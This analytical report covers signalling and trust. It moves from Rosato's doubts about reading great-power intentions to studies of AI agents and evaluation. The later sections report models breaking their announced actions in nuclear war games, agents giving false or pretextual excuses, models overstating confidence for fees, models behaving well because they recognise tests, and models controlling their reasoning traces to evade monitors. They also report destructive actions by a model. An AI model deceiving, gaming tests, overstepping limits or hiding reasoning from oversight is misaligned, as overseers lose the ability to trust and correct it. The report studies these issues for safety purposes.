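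If governments do the same, an unreadable rival will look hostile to officials who already expect hostility. Observers can also have good reason to count silence against an actor. In the first example in this report, the friendly gesture raised the observer's belief by only 3 points, but leaving it out lowered that belief to one in three. A benign actor may therefore be worse off if it stops trying to be clear, even if observers largely discount its efforts.

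Observers also should not ignore legible behaviour altogether. If they did, hostile actors would have no reason to stage it, and it would become informative again, as in the model of staged appetites.

### Rosato's pessimism about great powers

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, has made the most general case for doubting what states can learn about each other. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that states cannot reliably judge another state's intentions, meaning its plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term, from either its domestic characteristics or its behaviour. He concludes that competition will remain the norm among states.

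Rosato set out the reasoning in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the state's plans, and they want to keep those plans secret and can lie if pressed. Other states therefore have to rely on indirect clues. Scholars have suggested judging a state by whether it seeks security or dominance, whether it shares the observer's ideology, and whether it is a democracy. Rosato answers that scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany sought security or dominance, even with the archives and the benefit of hindsight. He adds that a state that seeks only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals.

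He is equally doubtful that behaviour reveals intentions. A state could show that it was peaceful by cutting its forces sharply, but great powers rarely do this because it might leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. It could buy only defensive weapons, but at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 states could not agree which weapons were defensive. It could join an institution that forbids aggression, but the main security institutions have provided little evidence of their members' intentions because they have not allowed penalties against powerful states that break the rules. Past conduct is a poor guide because leaders and circumstances change.

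Rosato's brief also claims that the major institutions have not required explicit renunciations of force. This is one of his weaker points, because the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force against other states. His point about penalties is stronger, because the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves.

Rosato's objection to arms reductions also differs from the four-step argument, which holds that friendly acts are worthless as evidence because hostile states would perform them too. His main complaint is that benign states seldom dare to perform the acts that would be convincing. Good evidence is therefore scarce, but a deep cut in forces is still strong evidence if hostile states would almost never make one, even if few benign states would either. Gorbachev made concessions of this rare kind, and Reagan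 and Shultz took them seriously.

Rosato also argues that hostile states have a reason to look peaceful, while peaceful states may hide their plans or look aggressive to deter others. This makes secrecy weaker evidence of hostility between governments than between friends. Suppose 80% of hostile states keep their plans secret, and so do 60% of benign ones. A rival who starts out 50% confident that a state is benign would drop only to 43% if the state is secretive, but would rise to 67% if it is open, because benign states are twice as likely to be open. A benign state can therefore still gain by being legible, if it can tolerate the loss of deterrence.

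Rosato thinks all these problems are much less serious than the fact that intentions can change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. This is the most serious difficulty for legible behaviour, because even an actor that is completely honest about its present plans may be unable to speak for its successors. Only acts that constrain whoever is in charge later, such as dismantling weapons that would take years to rebuild, can help, and their effect will eventually wear off.

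### What his critics can answer

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal, *International Security*. All four critics have written books on the subjects in dispute. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are known for theories in which states with limited aims can reassure one another, Mark Haas for work on how ideology shapes leaders' perceptions of threat, and John Owen for work on peace between liberal states.

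Rosato returned to the debate in a 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. Its chapter *Against Optimism* examines the main arguments that great powers can sometimes estimate each other's intentions with confidence. Some hold that a state may occasionally get first-hand information about another's intentions, and others that the other state's declarations, interests or actions may be a reliable guide. The most interesting argument is that many clues can be dependable together even if each is only slightly informative.

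The arithmetic supports this argument at first. Suppose benign states show each of five independent clues 60% of the time, and hostile states show each 40% of the time. Seeing one clue raises an observer's belief that a state is benign from 50% to 60%, and seeing all five raises it to 88%. But if one hostile state in twenty stages all five clues, seeing all five raises that belief only to 57%, because most of the hostile states that show every clue are deceivers.

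A few such deceivers therefore do far more damage to a combination of clues than to a single one. The damage depends largely on whether the same people control all the clues. A ministry can coordinate its speeches, troop movements and diplomacy, but would find it harder to coordinate what its allies say in private, what its factories order and what its officials write to one another. These last clues are closer to indices, and a state that wants to be believed can help by letting others see them.

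Critics can also question how much confidence a state needs. In Rosato's brief, states that are not confident of a rival's peaceful intentions see any unfavourable shift in military power as threatening. But a government may respond differently to a 5% risk of attack than to a 50% one. Suppose arming brings a loss of 2, and being attacked without having armed brings an extra loss of 20. The government should arm only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. Evidence that lowers its estimate from 15% to 5% would change its decision without making it certain that the rival is peaceful.

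Rosato could reply that great powers have far more to lose. If being caught unprepared did 2,000 units of harm, the government should arm whenever the chance of attack was above 0.1%, and it is hard to imagine behaviour convincing enough to lower a rival's estimate that far. But arming can provoke the other side, as Rosato stresses. If the provocation did an expected 100 units of harm, the threshold would rise to about 5%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous precautions are, as well as how well states can read one another.

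Rosato concludes that conflict between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise. Uncertainty about intentions gives both countries a reason to compete, but it doesn't determine how hard they will compete or whether they will also take steps to reduce the danger. His argument better supports the claim in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* that great powers can rarely, if ever, be confident that their peers have benign intentions.

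Rosato argues that Germany and Russia were not confident of each other's intentions even between 1871 and 1890, a case other scholars have regarded as an example of mutual trust. Germany gave a veiled warning during this period, in 1876, which a Russian diplomat cited as the reason for dropping the idea of war with Austria-Hungary. Russia could act on what Germany would do next without knowing what Germany wanted in the long run.

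## How AI agents read each other's signals

Language models now schedule, negotiate and advise on people's behalf. When the other party is also a language model, each has to decide how far to believe the other. Payne (2026) tested this in *AI Arms and Influence* by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

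The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each option had a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Each turn, a model assessed its rival and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced one action and chose an action to take, which could be different.

Both sides moved at once, and according to Payne's account of the decision process, neither received the other's announcement until the next turn, too late for it to serve as a warning. (Another passage in the same appendices describes announcements as a channel of communication within the turn.) A panel showed each model what its rival had announced and done over the last five turns, and the most serious breaches stayed in view for longer.

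### Announcements and ratings

Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other. About 70% of actions matched. The models also rated each other's credibility as they played.

| Model | Action matched | Went further than announced | Did less than announced | Rivals rated it highly credible | Rivals rated it not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
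| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 21% |

The models also rated each rival's resolve, meaning whether it followed through on its stated aims. They rated GPT-5.2 highly credible 51% of the time, Claude 46% and Gemini 26%.

The observers rated the least reliable model last, so they did learn from the record. But they rated GPT-5.2 and Claude almost identically. When the two models departed from their announcements, GPT-5.2 usually did less than it had announced, while Claude usually did more. A rival preparing for the next turn needs to know which to expect, and a single credibility rating doesn't show this.

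The announcements would have been useful if rivals had seen them in time. The models' own forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's action about 59% of the time. Believing the announcements would have given more accurate predictions on average, even though making one carried no penalty and players did not have to follow it.

### Reliable when little was at stake

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they were below 200 on the scale, a range that covers everything up to moving nuclear weapons forward. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than announced, and above 500, 60% did. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later, and says that rivals failed to adapt although their panels showed the pattern. Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other two models.

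Part of the pattern comes from the measure. The lowest options sit close together, so a model that announced a diplomatic protest (3) and then raided the border (50) counts as having kept its word. Between 350 and 950, neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so any difference counts as a mismatch. Payne also seems to have sorted the turns by what Claude did, which will usually make severe actions look understated because there are few higher options to announce.

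A rival hears the announcement first and needs to know what action will follow. Payne's overall figures imply that about three-quarters of Claude's actions were below 200. In 100 turns, Claude would therefore have taken about 75 low-level actions and 25 more serious ones, about 17 of which went further than it had announced. If all 17 followed low announcements, a low announcement preceded a more serious action about 18% of the time. A rival would have been right to believe most of Claude's announcements, but it would still have needed to guard against the possibility that Claude would go further.

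It is less certain that Claude planned this. As evidence, Payne quotes a passage where Claude explains why it is escalating above "my predicted opponent action". But the game required every model to explain how its action compared with its forecast of the rival's move, and the passage doesn't mention the announcement.

GPT-5.2 noticed the gaps between Claude's signals and its actions. In one game it wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them", and elsewhere it blamed "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not predict its own behaviour. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own habits onto a rival that broke its word on purpose. In Jervis's terms, GPT-5.2 may have mistaken manipulation for an index of weak control. Under either explanation, Claude was likely to go further than it said on the next turn. GPT-5.2 failed to use this in its forecasts, which were 43 points too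 low on average.

### A record of empty threats

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. It won six of the eight with a deadline. In one of these, where the losing government would be overthrown, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On the next turn it announced and chose a series of nuclear strikes, which a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had forecast a conventional offensive, citing its rival's pattern of "say-do" gaps.

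GPT-5.2's announcement on the decisive turn was accurate, though Payne presents the episode as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint. Gemini had learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats, much as Israeli intelligence learned to discount Sadat's, and could not tell from the record which threat was real. Rivals could also learn to believe GPT-5.2. They rated its resolve highly credible 43% of the time in games without deadlines and 67% of the time in games with deadlines, where it followed through more often.

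### Accidents that looked like plans

Whenever a model chose an option at the nuclear level, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that model was informed of the accident. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the rival, but none said that its escalation had been unintended.

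Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. The comparison is fair, but a careful rival would still have thought each move well beyond an announcement more likely deliberate than not, while keeping some doubt. By a rough count from Payne's figures, players made about 105 such moves, and accidents could account for as many as four in ten of them.

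Admitting that an escalation was accidental might not have helped much, because a model that had escalated on purpose could say the same. Some models saw an advantage in staying silent. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival now probably thought Gemini more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to keep its gains. The rival had no way of knowing that the escalation was unplanned.

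Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that AI agents need to distinguish mistakes from intentional deviations. They caution that models' success on tests of reasoning about other minds depends on how the questions are posed, and does not show that the reasoning holds up over a long interaction. GPT-5.2's games are consistent with this caution, since the model could describe its rival well and still mispredict what it would do.

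### What a role-play cannot show

Some of the suspicion came from the prompts. They described one leader as unpredictable and fond of bravado, and described that leader to the other side as having low predictability. Gemini was staying close to its assigned character when it wrote "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its distinctive style. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show what any of them would suspect of a rival without a prompt describing that rival.

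The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so the models' aggression was partly a response to the scoring. The models gave each other almost no reassurance to judge. None chose any of the eight options that conceded something, and the mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices. The games therefore provide some evidence of how models treat threats, but very little of whether they would believe a friendly act.

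Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern firmly, and newer models will behave differently. A model may also recognise that a crisis is fictional, and so might be judging its rival as another player in a game. The results still show that models can track a rival's record and reason about deceit without being asked to, and that doing so does not guarantee a good forecast.

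### Excuses at the office

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a staffing meeting at a company, which is closer to the work people already give to AI agents. Each member of a small team leaves the division of tasks to an agent that can read her messages and post in her name. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have to take different tasks, and one task requires working with Bob. Both have told colleagues in confidence that they refuse to work with him because of harassment and sexist comments. The agent chairing the discussion presses anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle".

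Alice's agent can make up a reason, reveal what she said in confidence, refuse to explain, or accept the task she dreads. Taraz and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, for a total of 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. Forty-one made a false claim, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 made only true statements but presented a lesser consideration as the real reason.

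Instructions affected what the agents revealed much more than whether they misled. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed that Bob was the problem. A general instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%. In a test with 100 agents, 30 made false claims when ordered never to lie on Alice's behalf, compared with 28 without that order.

One variant shows how an observer could recognize an excuse. A colleague asks Alice for a meeting at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes the same time for the first meeting on their task. In eight of ten runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, Alice's agent cited the colleague's meeting as a reason not to work on Bob's task. When Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually offered to move the colleague's meeting. Treating a movable meeting as fixed is therefore good evidence of a hidden motive, at least with this model.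 Three other models each used the excuse in at most two of ten runs, so an observer would need to know which model the agent runs on.

Taraz and colleagues also had an AI judge read the full reasoning and messages from 82 runs under the strict confidentiality instruction. It found 187 occasions on which an agent suspected or concluded that another was not being truthful. Ninety-five concerned what someone had said or agreed earlier, and only 32 concerned pretexts or selective accounts. The agents defending Alice and Carol misled others through selective accounts more often than through false claims, so agents seem to have been better at questioning statements they could check against the record. The comparison is loose, because the judge counted doubts about everyone in the meeting, not just these agents.

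Some of the doubts were well reasoned. Agents became suspicious when someone cited an obstacle that was easy to work around, such as a conflict with only one proposed meeting time. They also used their own hidden motives to guess at those of others. In 62 of the 82 runs, the agent for one data scientist considered whether the other was avoiding Bob too. ("Maybe Alice also doesn't want to work with Bob!" wrote Carol's agent in one.) This guess was correct, but it was easy to make because the same model ran every agent in the meeting and Alice and Carol were in mirror-image positions. This kind of reasoning worked much less well for GPT-5.2 against a rival that behaved differently.

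Bob's agent had no such secret to reason from. In the 38 runs of the main version where nobody clearly disclosed the problem, it explicitly considered in only eight that the refusals might be about Bob, and it dismissed the idea in six of those. The excuses therefore mostly worked on Bob's agent. It is unknown how often the agents' other doubts were right, because the judge recorded them without checking them. All the results come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates would hold elsewhere.

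### How confident to sound

An AI system paid to do people's work has a simpler reason to mislead them, because they are more likely to hire it if it sounds sure of itself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a signalling game. A user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay a smaller fee to an AI that may fail. The AI knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports high or low confidence. An honest AI always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how likely it is to succeed, and she sees how well it does only if she hires it.

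She should hire the AI when

chance of success > 1 − (cost of doing it herself − fee) / value of success

Suppose a user can hire an AI for a fee of 1 or do the task herself at a cost of 4, and success is worth 10. If she is sure to succeed on her own, she gains by hiring the AI only when its chance of success is above 70%. Suppose also that the AI succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and that half of all tasks are easy. Without a report, she expects it to succeed 60% of the time, so she does the work herself. If it truthfully reports high confidence, her estimate rises to 90% and she hires it.

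Strategic AIs will report high confidence on every task if that is the only way to get hired. Suppose there are 100 honest AIs and 100 strategic ones. Of the honest AIs, 50 will report high confidence, and 45 of those will succeed. All 100 strategic AIs will report high confidence, and 60 will succeed. So 105 of the 150 AIs that report high confidence will succeed, or exactly 70%. If fewer than half of the AIs are honest, the rate falls below 70%, and the person hiring should ignore what the AI says and do every task herself.

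Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed that every AI was honest, she would blame bad luck when an AI failed after a confident report. A strategic AI could then bluff on a hard task without damaging its reputation, so it would, and her belief would be wrong.

An AI can also have strategic reasons to report low confidence. If it does, it doesn't get the task, so nobody sees it fail. And if all the other strategic AIs claim high confidence, it will look honest and get chosen next time. Arghal and colleagues find that an AI will understate its confidence on an easy task only if the user thinks most AIs are dishonest, and that an AI that cares little enough about the future will always overstate its confidence.

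They then put a language model in the strategic role and told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In the example above, if it also claimed high confidence on every easy task, the chance of success given a confident report would be only 68%, up from 60% without one. A user who knew this would do all the work herself, including the easy tasks the AI could have done well for less.

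Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reports destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. They attribute 71% of that loss to information that was no longer in the reports, which even the shrewdest user could not recover. When dinner guests all exaggerate their appetite by the same amount, the host can subtract the exaggeration. But here there are only two possible reports, so the user cannot tell a bluff from a true claim.

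The model also bluffed less than the theory predicted where constant bluffing would have been profitable, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to hire it and how secure its reputation was. An observer trying to correct for exaggeration would therefore do better to use measured rates of bluffing than to assume that the AI maximises its income. But the experiment gave the model a motive to mislead, so it doesn't show how many of the systems a user actually deals with have one.

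### A test with the same act staged and unplanned

These studies don't establish how much a model discounts an act because it may have been a performance. Payne's accidents come closest to testing this, since a planned and an unplanned escalation could look identical, but rivals received no evidence about which was which. The excuse experiment changed the motive of the agent making the excuse, but not what its colleagues knew about it. A fairly simple experiment with AI observers could test the four-step argument's prediction that suspicious observers will dismiss legible behaviour.

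The experimenter would describe one act, such as a neighbour withdrawing two brigades from the border, in the same words every time and change only the evidence that it was staged. The model would estimate the chance that the neighbour is hostile before and after learning of the act. So that the correct estimate is known, the experimenter would state that hostile and benign neighbours are equally common, and that 60% of benign ones and 10% of hostile ones withdraw troops when they think nobody is looking. A second set of descriptions would replace the withdrawal with an advance and swap the two percentages.

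| What the model learns about the neighbour | Correct estimate of hostility after a withdrawal | Correct estimate of hostility after an advance |
|---|---|---|
| It does not know that a satellite is watching | 14% | 86% |
| It has the satellite's timetable, and a third of the states that would not otherwise act this way would do so for show | 35% | 65% |
| It has the timetable, but no state would act this way for show | 14% | 86% |

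In the second row, a model that kept its estimate at 14% after the withdrawal would be trusting the withdrawal too much, and one that went back to 50% would be discounting it too much. The third row checks whether the model discounts an act that nobody would have faked, merely because the neighbour knew about the satellite.

Including the advance guards against a second mistake, in which a model might simply rate any state that has obtained a satellite timetable as more hostile. Such a model would raise its estimate of hostility in both columns. Good reasoning raises the estimate after the withdrawal but lowers it after the advance, because a frightened state may want to look dangerous. The description should also mention the timetable without using words such as "staged", which already imply bad faith.

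Each version would need its own fresh conversation, since a model that saw two together could work out what the experimenter was comparing. Each would also need many repetitions in different wording, because a model's answers vary. After giving its estimate, the model should have to make a decision, such as how many of its own troops to keep at the border. Participants in Quek's experiments said that costly threats were credible but did not back down in response to costly signals in a game, and models may show a similar gap between what they say and what they do.

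Supplying the percentages tests whether a model can reason from them, but real observers have to guess them. Another version of the test would leave them out and ask the model, in a separate conversation, what percentage of hostile states would fake a withdrawal. If the model discounted a withdrawal more than its own guess justified, its reasoning would be too suspicious. If the discount matched the guess, any excess suspicion would come from the guess, and better information about how hostile states behave might correct it.

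Payne's game could be used for a version of this test with little change. After a player escalated further than it had announced, its rival would receive an intercepted message. The message would report a technical fault in some games, an order to escalate in others, and an order to escalate and make it look like a fault in the rest. The escalation would be the same each time, so any difference in the rival's next forecast would come from the message.

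## Judging an AI system that may know it is watched

Developers test an AI system before releasing it to find out how it will behave afterwards, when nobody checks most of what it does. Good behaviour in a test is an index of good behaviour after release only if the developer believes that the system isn't behaving well because of the test. A system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

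*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment (real use). It separates this from a model's propensity to wonder whether it is being tested and to act on the answer. Recognising tests makes a model harder to judge only if it changes how the model behaves. Such a change need not involve a plan to deceive, because training may have made the model more careful with anything that looks like a test.

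Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is unsound, meaning it would misbehave in real use. Sound models pass a given test 99% of the time, and unsound models that don't recognise it as a test pass 20% of the time. If no unsound model recognises the test, a pass raises the developer's confidence that the model is sound from 50% to 83%. If half of all unsound models recognise every test and always behave well in them, a pass raises it only to 62%. More tests hardly help in the second case, where ten passes out of ten would leave the developer only 64% confident, compared with almost certain in the first.

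### How often models recognise a test

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often it appears in a model's writing. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures may not be comparable.

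Such counts give a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

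Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked short questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so pure guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

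They treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. If a model benefited from developers' continued trust in their tests, it would have a reason to answer these questions wrongly, so its answers are signals too.

The answers also depend on the question. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks built around realistic work. It almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive for the conversations, but nearly always did when asked where they had come from. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

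### Conduct in ordinary use

A developer who watches a system in real use doesn't have to assume that it behaves there as it did in tests, and a system that doesn't suspect it is being watched has no reason to behave differently for an observer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some of its own staff a model trained for long tasks. Their use revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited use.

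Ordinary use is least informative about the worst risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet. A model that has written honest code and polite emails for a year has had few chances to do serious harm, so its record is weak evidence of how it would act if it had more. Patell and Guest's power shift problem has the same form, since an actor's conduct under constraint may reveal little about how it would act once the constraint is gone.

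Ordinary use also stops being unwatched once developers rely on it to judge a model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, both internally and externally. A model that learned this from its training data or instructions would have as much reason to behave well in ordinary use as in a test. Its good conduct would then be weaker evidence of how it would behave unwatched, though people would still benefit from it while the monitoring lasted.

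Developers can also replay real work as a test. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, through a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably better evidence than an invented scenario, because real tasks have loose ends that a test writer wouldn't think to include. But the number of flags depends on what the flagging system can detect. If it relies partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

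### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace resembles the ambassador's intercepted cable. The model writes it to work out what to do, and a hard problem may need more steps than the model can manage without writing them down. If the model is planning to cheat, the plan may well appear in the trace. OpenAI relies on this and has called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

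An index must be linked to the actor's intentions and outside the actor's control, and a model's reasoning trace can fail to meet either condition. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two measurable proxies for how much a monitor can learn from a trace, and they closely match these conditions. The first is how well a model reasons without writing anything down. The better it does this, the less its trace has to contain, which weakens the link between the trace and the model's intentions. The second is how well a model can control how its trace reads.

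In March 2026, OpenAI published reassuring evidence on control in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with extra instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when told to would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

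Six months later, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview for Astra that the model is less monitorable than Sol, better at controlling its trace, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports controllability of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability at most output lengths.

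These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and it sometimes succeeded. They are evidence of what Astra can do on request, not of what it does unasked. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A model that behaves better and a model that discloses less would both write cleaner traces, so a reader can't tell them apart from the traces alone.

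When a model may know it is watched, a clean trace loses more of its value as evidence than an admission does. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 tasks and mentions it in 80 of those traces. Of the 920 clean traces, 20 come from tasks where it cheated, or about 2%. If the model mentions cheating in only 30 traces, 70 of the 970 clean traces come from tasks where it cheated, or about 7%. A trace that openly plans to cheat remains just as strong evidence of cheating, because a model that isn't cheating has little reason to write one.

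Part of the change may come from how OpenAI built the model. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) explains that a new architecture lets OpenAI's models think for longer before producing each piece of the trace, which leaves a sparser record of the same amount of thinking. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might go further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW (2026), a technology news site, noted that people on both sides of the dispute had co-written a July 2025 paper that called monitoring traces a new and fragile opportunity.

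OpenAI has become more pessimistic about monitoring reasoning traces. In December 2025 it found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In November 2026 it found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace, and that models that are better at predicting text, or that have certain architectures, reason better without a trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other, but it now expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

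### Why graders should not read the trace

Developers can ruin a trace as an index by rewarding models for how the trace reads. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score from the graders, some of which are language models. Suppose a grader reads the trace and lowers the model's score whenever the trace shows a plan to cheat. The model could learn to avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about cheating less. If the second is easier to learn, the model will keep cheating and its traces will no longer show it.

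OpenAI therefore tries to keep its graders from seeing the trace. In an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, it explains that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning in training to preserve monitorability. The policy is an extreme version of Frankel and Kartik's advice to commit to a lower weight in advance. OpenAI gives the trace no weight in training, where the model adapts to what earns a reward, so that it can rely on the trace when monitoring.

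OpenAI has not always kept to this policy. It discovered that graders had accidentally seen traces during some of the training of models it had already released. It fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the traces had become less revealing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

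Training can still push a model to hide its plans even if no grader ever sees its reasoning traces. When a monitor catches a model planning something harmful, the developers will want to change the training until the problem stops appearing, and it would also stop appearing if the model merely stopped writing about its plans. This pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from grading traces, because it comes from occasional human decisions rather than the score on every task.

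### Measurements of internal states

A model's internal states are the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing each word. Everything the model does depends on them, including any reasoning it doesn't write down, so in principle they are linked more tightly to its behaviour than its trace is. But they are hard to interpret. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to the numbers from two sets of prompts to tell the sets apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with scores above 70% on the scale that Li and colleagues used.

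A probe like this shows that the two kinds of prompt look different inside the model, but not that the model has concluded that someone is testing it. Exam questions often have a recognisable layout, and the probe may be detecting that. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on format and more on context, so a probe that detects format could miss many of the cues a larger model uses.

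Measurements of a model's internal states can help when its behavior is ambiguous. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and these could have been mistakes. Anthropic's analysis of its internal states indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them. If that interpretation is correct, the actions are less likely to have been mistakes. But it could be wrong, because a pattern that appears when a model processes descriptions of wrongdoing might also appear when it considers a forbidden action and sees nothing wrong with it.

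Researchers can also alter a model's internal states to see how much of its good conduct depends on suspecting that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an attempt to suppress the internal patterns associated with test awareness and related ideas. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. If the digest is accurate, some of the model's refusals depended on its suspecting a test, though the suppression may also have disturbed other things.

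Internal states would stop being an index in the same way that traces would. If developers rewarded a model for scoring well on a probe, training might change the pattern the probe detects without changing the behaviour. A probe is therefore most useful to a developer who never trains against it. OpenAI says Astra's results make it more important to develop ways of auditing models that go beyond the trace. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors OpenAI signed agreements with in November 2026, will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

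### When the model is the suspicious observer

A model being tested may also have to judge whether the situation is real. The tester is then the actor, and the model is the observer, looking for details that the tester would not have thought to fake.

Studies have identified several cues that make a model suspect it is being tested. It may recognise a benchmark from its training data, or infer from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the model suspected a test partly because the questions were extremely specific and contained obscure personal content. Few people need such exact information about obscure subjects.

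A lack of spontaneity seems to be another cue. One question in Li and colleagues' study asked whether a conversation seemed to have emerged naturally, with informal phrasing and follow-ups that reacted to what came before. For four of the six models, the combination of questions they found that best brought out the model's ability to spot tests included this one.

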